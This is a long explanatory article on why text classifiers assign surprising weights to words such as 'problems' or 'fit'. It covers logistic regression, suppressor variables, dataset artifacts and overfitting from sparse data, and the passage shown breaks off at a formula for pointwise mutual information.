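# Counterintuitive Predictive Features and Overfitting Artifacts in Text Classifiers

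## Text classifiers, their features and what makes a feature counterintuitive

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "positive" or "negative" for a product review, or "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Most classifiers do this by weighing properties of the text, some of which make little sense to a human reader as evidence for a class. In *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) trained classifiers on Amazon reviews and found that the word "problems" counted as evidence for a positive review and "fit" as evidence for a negative one. Phrases like "without any problems" help explain the first result. An analyst who finds such a word has to decide whether it reflects a real habit of reviewers, a coincidence in the data, or a quirk of how someone put the data together, and can't tell which from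 the word's oddness alone.

### From words to a probability

A classifier of this kind learns from a training set, a collection of texts with their correct labels. The texts must first be converted to numbers. A feature is a measurable property of a text that the classifier uses. The simplest scheme, called "bag of words", has one feature for every word in the vocabulary, whose value is the number of times the word occurs in the text. It ignores word order. scikit-learn's *Feature extraction*, a documentation page for a Python library, gives the example of a statement and a question that contain the same words and so get identical numbers. For the same reason, "no problems" and "endless problems" both raise the count of "problems" by one, and that count doesn't record which word came before it.

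Raw counts let words like "the" swamp everything else. The usual correction is TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency), which multiplies each count by a factor that grows as the word gets rarer:

idf(t) = ln[(1 + n) / (1 + df(t))] + 1

Here n is the number of texts and df(t) is the number of texts that contain the word t. In a collection of 200,000 reviews, a word in every review gets a factor of 1, and a word in 2,000 of them gets about 5.6. A last step rescales each text's values so that long and short texts are comparable. Qu and colleagues removed stop words, which are very common words that supposedly carry no content, and used the TF-IDF values of the remaining single words. If the stop list includes "no", the phrase "no problems" is reduced to "problems" before it reaches the classifier.

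Their classifiers were logistic regressions. As Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, set out, this model multiplies each feature x by a weight w (also called a coefficient), adds up the products together with a constant b, and turns the sum into a probability:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

They work through a short film review with six features and made-up weights, given here in parentheses. The review has three positive words (2.5 each), two negative words (−5.0 each), the word "no" (−1.2), three first- or second-person pronouns (0.5 each) and no exclamation mark (2.0). The logarithm of its length is 4.19 (0.7). With a constant of 0.1, the weighted sum is 0.833, which gives a probability of 0.70 that the review is positive.

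The sum z is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "positive" to the probability of "negative". A feature's weight is therefore the change in log-odds when that feature rises by one and the others stay the same. This increase multiplies the odds by e raised to the weight. One more positive word in the film review, for example, multiplies the odds by about 12. The textbook chapter *Logistic Regression* notes that a weight of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds.

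With TF-IDF, the sign of a weight means the same thing, but its size needs more careful interpretation. The rescaled values lie between 0 and 1, so a feature hardly ever rises by a full unit. A weight of 5 on a word whose value is 0.1 adds 0.5 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 1.6. The weight also measures what a word adds when every other feature stays the same, not the share of positive reviews among those that contain the word. A word can therefore occur more often in negative reviews than in positive ones and still get a positive weight, if other words in those negative reviews already account for the low rating.

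Weights give a global explanation, which describes the classifier's behaviour over all inputs. A local explanation identifies the words that pushed a single prediction one way or the other. For logistic regression, a word's local contribution is its weight times its value, so "problems" pushes in the same direction in every review. A neural network that takes context into account has no single weight per word, and the same word may push in different directions in different texts. Researchers then approximate a word's contribution, for instance with LIME, which fits a small linear model to the network's predictions around one text. As Qu and colleagues observe, global and local explanations have the same form (this feature matters for that label), and neither includes a reason.

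### Training, overfitting and new data

Training adjusts the weights to give the correct labels the highest probability. The penalty for each text is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. For the film review, the penalty is 0.36 if the review is positive and 1.2 if it is negative. After each text, the algorithm changes every weight by an amount proportional to the error times the feature's value. A word that is absent from the text has a value of zero, so its weight does not change. The weight of a rare word therefore depends on the few texts that contain it.

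A classifier overfits when it gives a very high weight to a feature that occurs in only one class by accident, and so fits details of the training set that will not recur. *Feature selection*, a section of a 2008 textbook, gives the example of the rare word "arachnocentric". If the word has nothing to do with China but every training document that contains it happens to be about China, the classifier may assign any new text containing it to that class. The common remedy, regularization, adds a penalty for large weights to the training objective, so a weight becomes large only if it improves the fit enough to offset the penalty. This shrinks accidental weights but does not remove all of them.

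To detect overfitting, researchers test a classifier on held-out data, which are texts from the same source that were not used in training. Qu and colleagues trained one classifier for each of five product categories, each on 200,000 reviews split evenly between one-star and five-star ratings, and tested it on 10,000 others. All five reached an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of at least 0.90. Such a score is good evidence that a classifier works overall, but a model with a large vocabulary can reach it even if some of its weights are accidental, so it is rather weak evidence about any one word. For the main part of their study, Qu and colleagues therefore kept only words whose removal from the model caused a statistically significant drop in performance.

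Out-of-distribution data, meaning texts from a different source, period or domain, are a harder test, and failures on them are harder to interpret. In the same study, the word "minutes" was associated with positive reviews of car products and negative reviews of pet products. A classifier trained on one category would weight the word wrongly in the other, even though the pattern is real in both. A feature's failure on out-of-distribution data therefore shows that the pattern does not extend to those data, but does not by itself show that the pattern was an accident.

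### What counts as counterintuitive, and where it comes from

Qu and colleagues call a feature "unintuitive" when it is predictive in the model, generalizes to test data, and is at odds with human intuition. They treated the 200 highest-weighted and 200 lowest-weighted words in each category as predictive, and used the held-out scores and the removal test as proxies for generalization. The conflict with intuition required a separate measurement.

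They name two reasons why a word with a large weight can look wrong. The classifier may have overfitted to anomalies in sparse training data, or the word may reflect a real phenomenon that isn't obvious from a bare statement that the word predicts the class. They set overfitting aside and study the hidden phenomena. Their definition already excludes many overfitted words, since an association that exists only by chance in the training sample should not generalize to test data. An analyst who has only a list of weights, and has not yet run any test, has no such help in telling the two kinds of word apart.

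Their conditions do not exclude a third possibility. Suppose someone collects positive reviews from one website and negative reviews from another, and the second site adds the words "verified buyer" to every text. "Buyer" will then predict negative reviews in the training data, and equally well in the held-out data, because those texts came from the same two sites. Such an association is a dataset artifact. It results from how the texts were collected or labelled, remains in an ordinary test split, and fails on data gathered differently.

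Published figures show that these associations can look reliable. *UNMASK* (2026) searches for what it calls spurious shortcuts in several places, including a task where the classifier must determine whether the second of two sentences follows from the first or contradicts it. When the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second "never" or "no", the odds of the label "contradiction" were about ten times as high as for other pairs. When the two sentences shared words, as they did in 88.5 per cent of pairs, the odds of "follows from" were about 3.5 times as high. All ten selected patterns were statistically significant on a validation split after correction for the number of tests. The cue with "always" and "never" makes some sense, since such sentences often do conflict. But a classifier can use it without capturing what the two sentences assert, and a significance test on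 data from the same source can't detect this.

### Measuring what people expect

Qu and colleagues used BART to find counterintuitive words without asking people about each one. BART is a language model that can estimate the probability that one text implies another. They gave it a sentence stating that a given word is positive or negative in Amazon reviews of a certain category, and took the resulting probability of "positive" as the word's score. This is zero-shot classification, because the model gets no labelled examples of the task. A score near 1 means that the word sounds positive, near 0 that it sounds negative, and near 0.5 that it suggests neither.

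They then compared the scores with human judgments of 600 words, 120 from each product category. Five people judged each word by intuition alone as positive, negative or "not sure", and the researchers averaged the answers, counting "not sure" as half. The correlation between the model's scores and these averages was 0.91, which is high, but the study's design probably raised it. The sample deliberately covered the whole range from obvious to puzzling words, and any method can easily place words as obvious as "great" and "terrible". Agreement on the puzzling words in the middle could be considerably weaker without lowering the overall correlation much.

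They used the score to pick out words with a strong positive weight and a score below 0.2, such as "problems", and words with a strong negative weight and a score above 0.8, such as "fit". They also included words with scores in between, for which people have no clear expectation. Fifty participants who saw words from this pool without further help named the correct sentiment half the time, no better than guessing. This result fits a mixture of misleading and uninformative words, since people who followed their intuition should have done worse than chance if every word had been misleading.

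The score measures expectation. It uses only a word and the name of a product category, not the training data or the classifier, so "problems" would get the same score whether its weight came from a habit of reviewers or from chance. The score therefore can't show whether a feature is valid.

Work on a related problem suggests that looking for surprising features may even turn up more useless ones. In *Interestingness First Classifiers*, Sato (2025) asked a language model to rank the columns of ordinary data tables by how interesting it would be if each column alone predicted the outcome. The model ranked humidity above light for predicting whether an office is occupied, although a rule based on light is right about 99 per cent of the time and one based on humidity about 85. Sometimes the top-ranked column had no predictive power. Sato's explanation is that columns seem more interesting when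 they look uninformative, and most columns that look uninformative really are. The study used tables of measurements, but the same reasoning applies to text. A surprising word is worth a closer look, but its being surprising is, if anything, a mild reason to doubt that it is predictive.

### When intuition has authority

How much doubt is reasonable depends on the task. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) distinguish two modes in which people use machine learning. In the emulating mode, as in recognizing objects in pictures, human judgment is the gold standard, so crowdworkers supply the labels and the model is trained to reproduce them. In the discovering mode, the labels come from events in the world, such as whether a defendant released on bail later committed a crime, or whether the writer of a hotel review had ever stayed at the hotel. *Understanding the Effect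 of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) concludes that crowdworkers cannot label data for such tasks because they do not know the answers.

In an emulation task, a feature that clashes with human judgment probably signals an error. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021) describes human performance as the upper bound in such tasks, and Lai and colleagues note that researchers usually assume a model that beats people has overfitted the dataset. In a discovery task, such a feature may be a real pattern that people have missed. People are poor at spotting fake reviews. Even after a tutorial, participants in the study by Lai and colleagues were right only about 60 per cent of the time, against more than 85 per cent for the models. The participants' surprise that "Chicago" marks a Chicago hotel review as fake is therefore weak evidence against the word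 as a predictive feature.

Lai and colleagues treat emulation and discovery as two ends of a continuum, and a classifier of product reviews does some of each. It emulates people when it labels a whole review, because anyone can read the review and tell whether the customer was pleased. It discovers patterns when it uses a single word as evidence, because hardly anyone knows how often pleased and displeased customers write "problems". A reader's judgment of the review therefore deserves far more trust than the same reader's judgment of the word.

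People still rely on intuition. In experiments reported in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022), participants were more likely to agree with a model's prediction when the explanation matched what they already believed. Chen and colleagues also argue formally that explanations derived from a model can teach people how the model behaves, but can help them see where it is wrong only if they have some intuition about the task. They acknowledge that this intuition may be mistaken. The difficulty is greatest in discovery tasks, where people have the least intuition and can most easily mistake a dataset artifact for an insight.

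## How ordinary word use makes a feature predictive but counterintuitive

A classifier learns a word's weight only from which texts contain the word and how those texts are labeled. A reader who sees the word alone thinks of its meaning, which often does not match that pattern because people deny things, leave things out, and use the same word for different purposes in different settings. As a result, a word's weight can look wrong even when the data are sound and the training has gone well.

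The best-documented examples come from the five Amazon review classifiers of Qu and colleagues, which covered automotive products, electronics, pet supplies, home and kitchen, and sports and outdoors. The training data included only one-star and five-star reviews, leaving out the mixed reviews in between, where people weigh a product's faults against its merits. For their main study, the researchers used 40 words per category, 20 from each end of the list of weights, all of which had passed the removal test. Passing that test makes it unlikely that the words are accidents of the training sample, but it doesn't explain why they help.

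### Phrases, omissions and product types

"Problems" seems to have a positive weight because of phrases that deny problems. When Qu and colleagues searched the training reviews for recurring phrases around each word, they found "no more problems" and "without any problems" in positive reviews, and "problems with" and "problems since" in negative ones. A model based on single-word counts combines all these uses, so the sign of the weight depends on which uses are more common and on what the other words in those reviews already account for.

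It is unclear why the denials outweigh the complaints. One possible reason is that displeased buyers name the defect (the strap broke, the battery died) and so need the general word less, while pleased buyers have no defect to name. Another is that complaints containing "problems" also contain many plainly negative words, which receive most of the negative weight during training. Qu and colleagues list phrases for both classes without counts, so the phrases show that the weight has a sensible reading, but not how much of the weight that reading explains.

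"Star" predicts negative reviews, although "5 star" and "star rating" are typical of positive ones. The negative phrases are "one star", "half star" and "negative star". One participant in the study pointed out that the best rating usually takes the plural. A simple bag of words treats "star" and "stars" as separate features, so "one star" adds to the count of "star" but "five stars" does not. "Money" also predicts negative reviews. It appears in the negative phrases "waste of money" and "want my money back", but also in the positive phrase "worth the money".

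Giving the classifier features for pairs of words, so that "one star" gets its own weight, is a partial remedy. Qu and colleagues accept that it resolves simple cases such as negation, but argue that the relevant context is often wider than a pair. Pair features also don't help with words whose sign depends on what people leave unsaid.

In reviews of car products, the word "fit" predicts a negative rating. Qu and colleagues explain that few buyers praise a part for fitting, because that is a minimum requirement, but buyers do complain when a part doesn't fit, because it is then useless. Suppose, as a made-up example, that every pleased customer received a part that fits and 5 per cent of them mention it, while 30 per cent of displeased customers received a part that doesn't fit and 80 per cent of those mention it. Among 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, "fit" would then occur in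 50 positive reviews and at least 240 negative ones, although the part fitted in 85 per cent of the purchases.

Negation also plays a role, since many of the complaints will contain "doesn't fit". Selective mention explains why positive uses of "fit" do not outnumber them. Participants in the study offered similar explanations for other words. One said that a product that merely works does not make people happy, and another that nobody mentions something as small as a seal unless it has failed. These explanations are plausible, but they were made after the fact. A direct check would compare how often buyers mention fit when the part fits and when it doesn't, but a set of reviews alone does not record which parts fitted.

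The habits also differ between products, which is why "minutes" has opposite signs for car products and pet products. Reviewers of car products typically use it to describe a quick installation ("5 minutes to install", "installs in minutes"), while reviewers of pet products typically use it to say that a product didn't last ("broke within minutes", "didn't last 5 minutes"). The word means the same in both cases, but the reviewers are timing different events. One classifier for all products would have hidden this difference, because its single weight for "minutes" would have followed the more frequent use, or come out near zero if the two uses balanced.

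### Function words

The weights of "problems", "fit" and "minutes" make sense once someone points out the phrase or the omission. Weights on function words, such as "the", "of" or "also", are mostly hard to explain this way. Qu and colleagues removed stop words before training, so their lists contain few if any of them, but elsewhere such words predict labels surprisingly well.

Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, kept only the stop words from each text and shuffled them. They then trained BERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text, to predict the label from these words. It correctly labelled 77.3 per cent of Yelp reviews and 68.7 per cent of IMDB film reviews, where guessing would give 50 per cent. With the full texts, BERT reached 97.6 and 94.2 per cent. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about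 a passage, it reached 63.1 per cent with the shuffled stop words and only 66.9 per cent with the full text.

Word frequencies are enough to find the signal without a neural network. Liusie and colleagues also compared how often each stop word occurred in positive and negative training texts, then multiplied the resulting ratios for all the stop words in a new text. This rule correctly classified 70.4 per cent of the Yelp reviews and 64.3 per cent of the IMDB reviews. Each stop word shifts the odds only slightly, but the shifts add up because a long review contains dozens of stop words.

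Liusie and colleagues go somewhat too far in regarding all of this signal as spurious. They reason that a person could see no connection between a shuffled list of stop words and a label, but the standard stop list they used includes "no", "not" and "very", which give some indication of a reviewer's mood even out of order. The shuffled list also preserves the approximate length of the review. Cues like these probably explain some of the 77 per cent, but the experiment can't separate that part from the rest.

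The researchers also tested whether classifiers trained on complete reviews pick up the same signal. A network with BERT's design but no pretraining, trained on full IMDB reviews, correctly classified 60.0 per cent of IMDB reviews when given only their shuffled stop words. The figure was 57.3 per cent for film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and 50.5 per cent for tweets, so part of the pattern seems to be common to film reviews in general, but it doesn't help with tweets. Yet when the researchers ranked the tweets by the stop-word rule learned from IMDB, the network still tended to classify the highly ranked ones as positive, applying a pattern from film reviews to texts where it doesn't hold. Pretrained BERT showed only a mild form of this, which suggests that a model with better evidence available relies less on function words.

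Saynova, Bruinsma and colleagues (*Class Explanations*, 2023) tried to separate such words from words with a subject matter. Their task was to decide whether a speech in the Swedish parliament came from a Social Democrat or a member of the Moderates, the main party of the right. They first removed most references to parties and politicians, because these would have made the task trivial. Two people who read 100 of the speeches were right 58 and 56 per cent of the time. A logistic regression on single words reached 77 per cent, and BERT reached 78 per cent. Adding two- and three-word phrases to the logistic regression did not improve its accuracy.

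The logistic regression gave large weights to "unemployed" and to a slogan of the Moderates about employment, as any follower of Swedish politics would expect. It also gave large weights to the Swedish for "also" and "in particular". Saynova and colleagues suggest that the models beat the human readers because they also exploit such small differences in frequency, while people look for clues about policy. These differences can be real, and earlier research that the paper cites has used function words to identify authors. But they give a reader nothing to reason about, and the researchers warn that they may reflect a few members who speak very often rather than the party as a whole.

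To sort the words, they took the ten that LIME rated most important for each speech and pooled them by party. They then ranked each party's words by total importance divided by number of occurrences, which lowers the rank of a word like "a" that occurs everywhere and rarely matters much. For the Moderates, the top-ranked terms included "left-wing government" and "benefits dependency", and the last three were the Swedish for "as" and the two forms of "a". A second ranking, based on numerical representations of word meaning from a separate language model, also placed terms such as "the budget bill" and "tax increases" far from generic vocabulary.

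Under the second ranking, BERT was right for 88 per cent of speeches where the ten words behind a prediction leaned towards political vocabulary, against 79 per cent where they leaned towards common words. Only 211 of the 2,000 speeches fell into the political group, and speeches full of policy terms may be easier to classify. The difference is still large enough to justify more caution about predictions that rest on common words. It does not show that those words are misleading, since 79 per cent is far above what the human readers achieved.

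### When one word corrects another

In every case so far, a word's weight matches the class in which the word occurs more often. A weight can also come from the word's relation to other words in the model, and then it may be unrelated to how often the word appears in each class.

In a hypothetical set of 100 negative and 100 positive shop reviews, the shop has added a paragraph about its "refund policy" to 20 of each kind. "Refund" appears without "policy" in 30 negative reviews, from customers who want their money back, and in 3 positive ones. The remaining reviews contain neither word.

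| Words in the review | Negative | Positive | Odds of "negative" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "refund" and "policy" | 20 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| "refund" only | 30 | 3 | 10 | 2.30 |
| neither | 50 | 77 | 0.65 | −0.43 |

A logistic regression that predicts the negative class from the presence of the two words fits a constant and two weights. With three parameters for three groups of reviews, it can match the log-odds of each group exactly without regularization. The constant must equal the log-odds for reviews with neither word, which is −0.43. For reviews with only "refund", the constant plus the weight of "refund" must equal 2.30, so that weight is +2.73. For reviews with both words, the constant plus both weights must equal 0, so the weight of "policy" is −2.30.

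"Policy" occurs in exactly 20 reviews of each class. By itself it reveals nothing about the label, and a model that used only this word would give it a weight of zero. In the model that also uses "refund", the weight of "policy" divides the odds of a negative review by ten. "Refund" appears both in complaints, which are nearly all negative, and in boilerplate, which is neutral. "Policy" identifies the boilerplate, so its weight cancels most of the increase in those odds from "refund".

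The sign can even reverse. If the boilerplate had appeared in 24 negative and 16 positive reviews, "policy" would be 50% more common among the negative ones, and its weight would still be −1.90. Regularization shrinks such weights. A strong enough penalty would bring the weight of "policy" close to zero, but a mild one would not change its sign.

Statisticians call a feature like "policy" a suppressor variable. It has no association with the label, but it improves predictions because the model can use it to remove irrelevant variation from another feature. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gives a medical example. If the normal level of a disease marker differs between men and women, a model can diagnose the disease more accurately by subtracting the baseline for the patient's sex, even when the disease is equally common in both sexes.

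*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) brought the problem to the attention of brain researchers, who had been reading classifier weights as maps of brain activity. In its simplest example, one sensor records the brain signal of interest plus the heartbeat, and a second records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second reading from the first, so the weights are 1 and −1. Anyone who reads those weights as a map will wrongly conclude that the second sensor also picks up the brain signal.

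In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the first sensor's readings have a correlation of 0.83 with the label and the second's only 0.04. Yet the best linear combination gives the second sensor twice the weight of the first and raises the correlation to 0.92. Both weights are positive, so a negative sign is not a reliable way to identify a suppressor. They conclude that neither the size nor the sign of a weight shows how a feature relates to the label, unless the features are uncorrelated with one another. Words in a text rarely are, because they occur together in phrases and topics, and a shop's boilerplate is an extreme case of this.

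### Reading weights and explanations with suppressors in mind

Tools that explain single predictions do not escape the problem. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what a range of popular methods give for a simple case. One feature contains the signal plus noise. A second contains only noise, which has a correlation c with the noise in the first. If s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two noises, the weights of the best possible classifier satisfy

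w₂ / w₁ = −c · s₁ / s₂

If the correlation is 0.8 and the useful feature has three times as much noise as the useless one, the useless feature gets 2.4 times the weight of the useful one, with the opposite sign. Ranking the features by the size of their weights would therefore put the useless one first.

Wilming and colleagues found that LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all give credit to the second feature whenever the noises are correlated. SHAP divides a prediction among the features, and integrated gradients add up the model's sensitivity to a feature along a path from a neutral input. Tests that delete or scramble a feature and measure how much worse the model performs also give the second feature credit in this case.

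The refund example shows why deletion tests behave this way. Setting the weight of "policy" to zero and leaving everything else unchanged makes the classifier 91 per cent sure that each boilerplate review is negative. The average training penalty per review rises from 0.61 to 0.73, which is worse than assigning a probability of one half to every review (0.69). Retraining without "policy" gives 0.65, so by this measure the word matters a good deal to the model. Accuracy is the same for all three versions, at 127 reviews out of 200, because half of the boilerplate reviews are misclassified whichever class they are assigned to. A removal test can therefore flag a suppressor, depending on the measure, and nothing in the test screens suppressors out. The filter that Qu and colleagues applied shows that a word is useful to the classifier, not that reviewers use it more in one class.

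Haufe and colleagues propose a correction for linear models. The analyst computes the covariance between the feature and the model's output, which measures how much the two rise and fall together across the dataset, and uses it instead of the weight. In the refund example, with the log-odds as output, the covariance is 0.34 for "refund" and −0.02 for "policy". They add that the analyst can use the true label instead of the output. The covariance of "policy" is then exactly zero. Wilming and colleagues confirm that the correction gives a suppressor no importance in their test case. They find the same for a few other methods, all of which use the correlations in the data and not just the model.

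Their result assumes that a feature is important only if it is statistically associated with the label, which not everyone will accept. This definition suits someone who wants to know how reviewers write, but not someone who wants to know what the classifier does, because the classifier uses "policy" and an explanation that hid this would be wrong about the model. The covariance has the opposite weakness, since it assigns importance to any word that tends to accompany influential words, even one whose weight is zero. Wilming and colleagues also note that their case is linear, with only two features, and that real suppressors are seldom perfectly unrelated to the label.

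Not every suppressor is a defect. *Feature salience* (2026) makes this point about watermarks in pictures. A model that uses a watermark only to subtract its effect from the pixels beneath is not taking a shortcut, and need not do worse on pictures without one. The refund classifier behaves the same way. Its weight on "policy" has no effect on reviews that omit the boilerplate and so don't contain the word. But the classifier can fail on reviews that use the word differently, because no training review contained "policy" without "refund". It would assign a 94 per cent probability of being positive to a complaint about a "warranty policy" that contained no other word in its vocabulary.

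It is hard to say how many of the puzzling words in review classifiers are suppressors, but the study by Qu and colleagues offers indirect evidence that most of theirs are not. Participants who saw what share of the reviews containing a word were positive named the sign of the word's weight correctly significantly more often than those who saw nothing. This would be unlikely if shares and weights usually disagreed. An individual word is easy to check by counting the texts of each class that contain it and seeing whether the balance agrees with the weight. If it does not, the explanation has to involve the words that accompany it.

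### A precedent from medicine

The standard warning about counterintuitive features comes from hospital records. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a US research project from the mid-1990s that trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. One of the models learned the rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of death, although doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia.

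The rule described the data correctly. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that asthmatics probably watch their breathing more closely and seek help sooner. The association came from factors missing from the model, much as the negative weight of "fit" comes from buyers who say nothing. But a hospital that followed the prediction would have sent asthmatics home, withdrawing the care that kept their risk low.

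The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients. They reasoned that if a simple rule learner had picked up the asthma pattern, the networks had surely learned it too, along with others that nobody could see. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more readable model on the records of 14,199 patients from the same project. It also assigned a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which justified the earlier caution.

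In a readable model, an expert can set the weight for asthma to zero or make it positive. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining is less safe because the weights of correlated features change, and some of them may take over the association. Caruana advises keeping such variables and editing what the model has learned from them. He also points out that an insurer estimating future costs would want to keep the asthma pattern, though it is dangerous in other uses, because it makes forecasts more accurate under existing care.

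Measuring accuracy after deployment might not reveal the danger. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) describe a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients with the longest predicted survival. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they no longer receive radiotherapy, although their tumours respond to it best. They die sooner, as predicted, and the model separates long from short survival even better than before.

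## How sparse training data makes uninformative words look predictive

"Problems", "fit" and the asthma rule all reflect something that happened outside the dataset, but the weight of a word like "arachnocentric" is an overfitting artifact. It results from a coincidence in the few training texts that contain the word.

Text is prone to such coincidences because vocabularies are large and most words in them are rare. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, used a 28,000-word vocabulary for SNLI, a collection of labelled sentence pairs. Those words could form 784 million ordered word pairs, and most of the pairs that occur at all will occur only once or twice. Distinguishing words more finely has a similar effect. Graham (2003), in *Better Bayesian Filtering*, describes how his spam filter went from about 23,000 features to 187,000 once it distinguished "free" from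 "FREE" and "free!", and words in the subject line from the same words in the body. He remarks that spreading the same emails over more features has the same effect as having fewer emails. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that if the vocabulary is very large and the dataset finite, many words will correlate with a label by accident.

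### How often chance favours one class

Take a large training set with equal numbers of positive and negative texts, and a word that has nothing to do with the label. Each text that contains the word is then positive or negative with equal probability, as in a coin toss. If k texts contain the word, the probability that they all fall in the same class is

2 × (1/2)^k

The factor of 2 is there because either class will do. For 10,000 such words, this gives:

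| Texts containing each word | Probability that all fall in one class | Expected one-sided words out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 5,000 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 625 |
| 10 | 1/512 | 20 |
| 20 | 1/524,288 | 0.02 |

If each word appears in 20 texts, a completely one-sided split is very unlikely. But about 118 of the 10,000 words would still split 16 to 4 or more unevenly by chance, which looks like odds of at least four to one.

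The coin-toss model is also somewhat optimistic because it treats the texts as independent. If two customers wrote all five reviews that contain a word, and each customer was consistently pleased or consistently displeased, there are only two tosses. The probability of a one-sided word then rises from 1/16 to 1/2. Names, model numbers and personal turns of phrase often cluster this way.

### Weights without a limit

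Suppose that "Tuesday" occurs in five positive reviews and no negative ones. If a logistic regression raises the weight of "Tuesday", the predicted probability of "positive" goes up for those five reviews and stays the same for all others. The fit therefore improves with every increase, by less and less each time, and no finite weight is the best one. Statisticians call this separation. Šinkovec, Geroldinger and Heinze (2019), in *Bring More Data!—A Good Advice?*, give the formula for a model with a single yes-or-no feature:

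weight = ln[(positive with × negative without) / (negative with × positive without)]

Here "positive with" is the number of positive texts that contain the word, and the other terms are defined the same way. No negative text contains "Tuesday", so the formula divides by zero for that word.

Combinations of words can separate the classes too. *Finite Sample Rates for Logistic Regression with Small Noise or Few Samples* explains that once some set of weights puts every training example on the correct side, multiplying all the weights by ever larger numbers drives the total error penalty to zero. Text data are easy to separate in this way. If every text contains at least one word that appears in no other text, a classifier can use the weights of those words to reproduce any labels, even random ones.

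In practice the software stops after a certain number of steps and reports the weight it has reached, so the weight's size mostly depends on when the software stopped. Šinkovec and colleagues note that software packages don't always warn the user.

Their article examines whether collecting more data is a good remedy. In one example, a study of 366 birds found intestinal parasites in none of the 17 seed-eaters, and this separation made the estimated effect of diet infinite. When the researchers extended the sample, 2 of 30 seed-eaters had parasites, which removed the separation. But in some simulated settings, the average sample needed to remove separation was nearly twelve times the original size. Analyzing the original data with a mathematical correction was more efficient than collecting more data in all but 4 of 72 settings.

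For a single word, that correction (named after the statistician David Firth) amounts to adding 0.5 to each of the four counts in the formula. If the training set has 1,000 reviews of each class, "Tuesday" then gets a weight of 2.4, which multiplies the odds of a positive review by 11. The weight is finite but still far too large for a word that is associated with positive reviews only by chance.

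### What penalties and cutoffs leave behind

Regularization keeps such weights finite, and *Logistic Regression* gives its two common forms. The training algorithm maximizes the total log-probability of the correct labels minus one of these terms, where α sets the strength of the penalty:

L2: α × (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

L1: α × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Suppose "Tuesday" appears in five reviews, all positive, and the other words in them leave the odds even. Raising the word's weight from zero improves the fit at a rate of 5 × (1 − P), where P is the model's probability that each of these reviews is positive. The rate starts at 2.5 and falls as P rises.

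Under L2, the penalty for increasing a weight w rises at a rate of 2αw, which starts at zero and grows with the weight. With α = 1, this rate equals the rate of improvement in fit at a weight of 0.78, which about doubles the odds. With α = 0.1, the two are equal at 2.3, which multiplies the odds by ten. A word that occurs in 500 positive reviews and no negative ones would get a weight of 4.1 with α = 1. L2 thus allows larger weights when there is more evidence, but it hardly ever sets a weight to exactly zero, so many words that look predictive only by chance keep modest weights.

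Under L1, the penalty grows at the same rate, α, whatever the size of the weight. If α is 2.5 or more, increasing the weight of "Tuesday" never improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty, so the weight stays at exactly zero. With α = 1, the weight rises until P reaches 0.8 and stops at 1.39. Under the same assumption of even odds, a word gets a nonzero weight only if the numbers of positive and negative texts containing it differ by more than 2α. With α = 3, any word that occurs in only five texts therefore gets a weight of zero, however informative it is. But of 10,000 uninformative words that each occur in 20 texts, about 1,150 would split 14 to 6 or more unevenly and get nonzero weights, though a word that split 14 to 6 would get a weight of only 0.2.

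L1 also tends to keep an arbitrary word from a group that occurs together. If "Hong" and "Kong" always appear in the same texts, only the sum of their weights affects the predictions. The L2 penalty is smallest when the weights are equal, but the L1 penalty is the same however the sum is split between two weights of the same sign, so the word that survives may depend on details of the software. When two words almost always occur together, as "battery" and "charge" do in some product categories, L1 tends to keep the one that fits the sample slightly better, and a new sample could reverse the choice. A word's absence from an L1 model is therefore poor evidence that the word is uninformative, and a puzzling word may be in the model because it occurs with an obvious one that L1 dropped.

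A cruder remedy is to ignore words below a minimum count. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, object that this removes only the worst cases, because words just above the cutoff then fill the top of the list. They cite a published ranking of baby names by mothers' education that included only names occurring at least ten times. Lucienne and Dov came first, and probably few of the top names occurred much more than ten times. By the coin-toss arithmetic, a cutoff of 5 texts still admits hundreds of accidental words from a large vocabulary. A cutoff of 20 excludes nearly all the accidental words that occur in only one class, but it also excludes every informative word found in fewer than 20 texts.

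### Ranking words by their association with a class

Analysts often skip the classifier and rank words directly by how strongly they go with a class. A popular measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares the share of a class y among the texts that contain a word with its share among all texts:

PMI = log[P(y | word) / P(y)]

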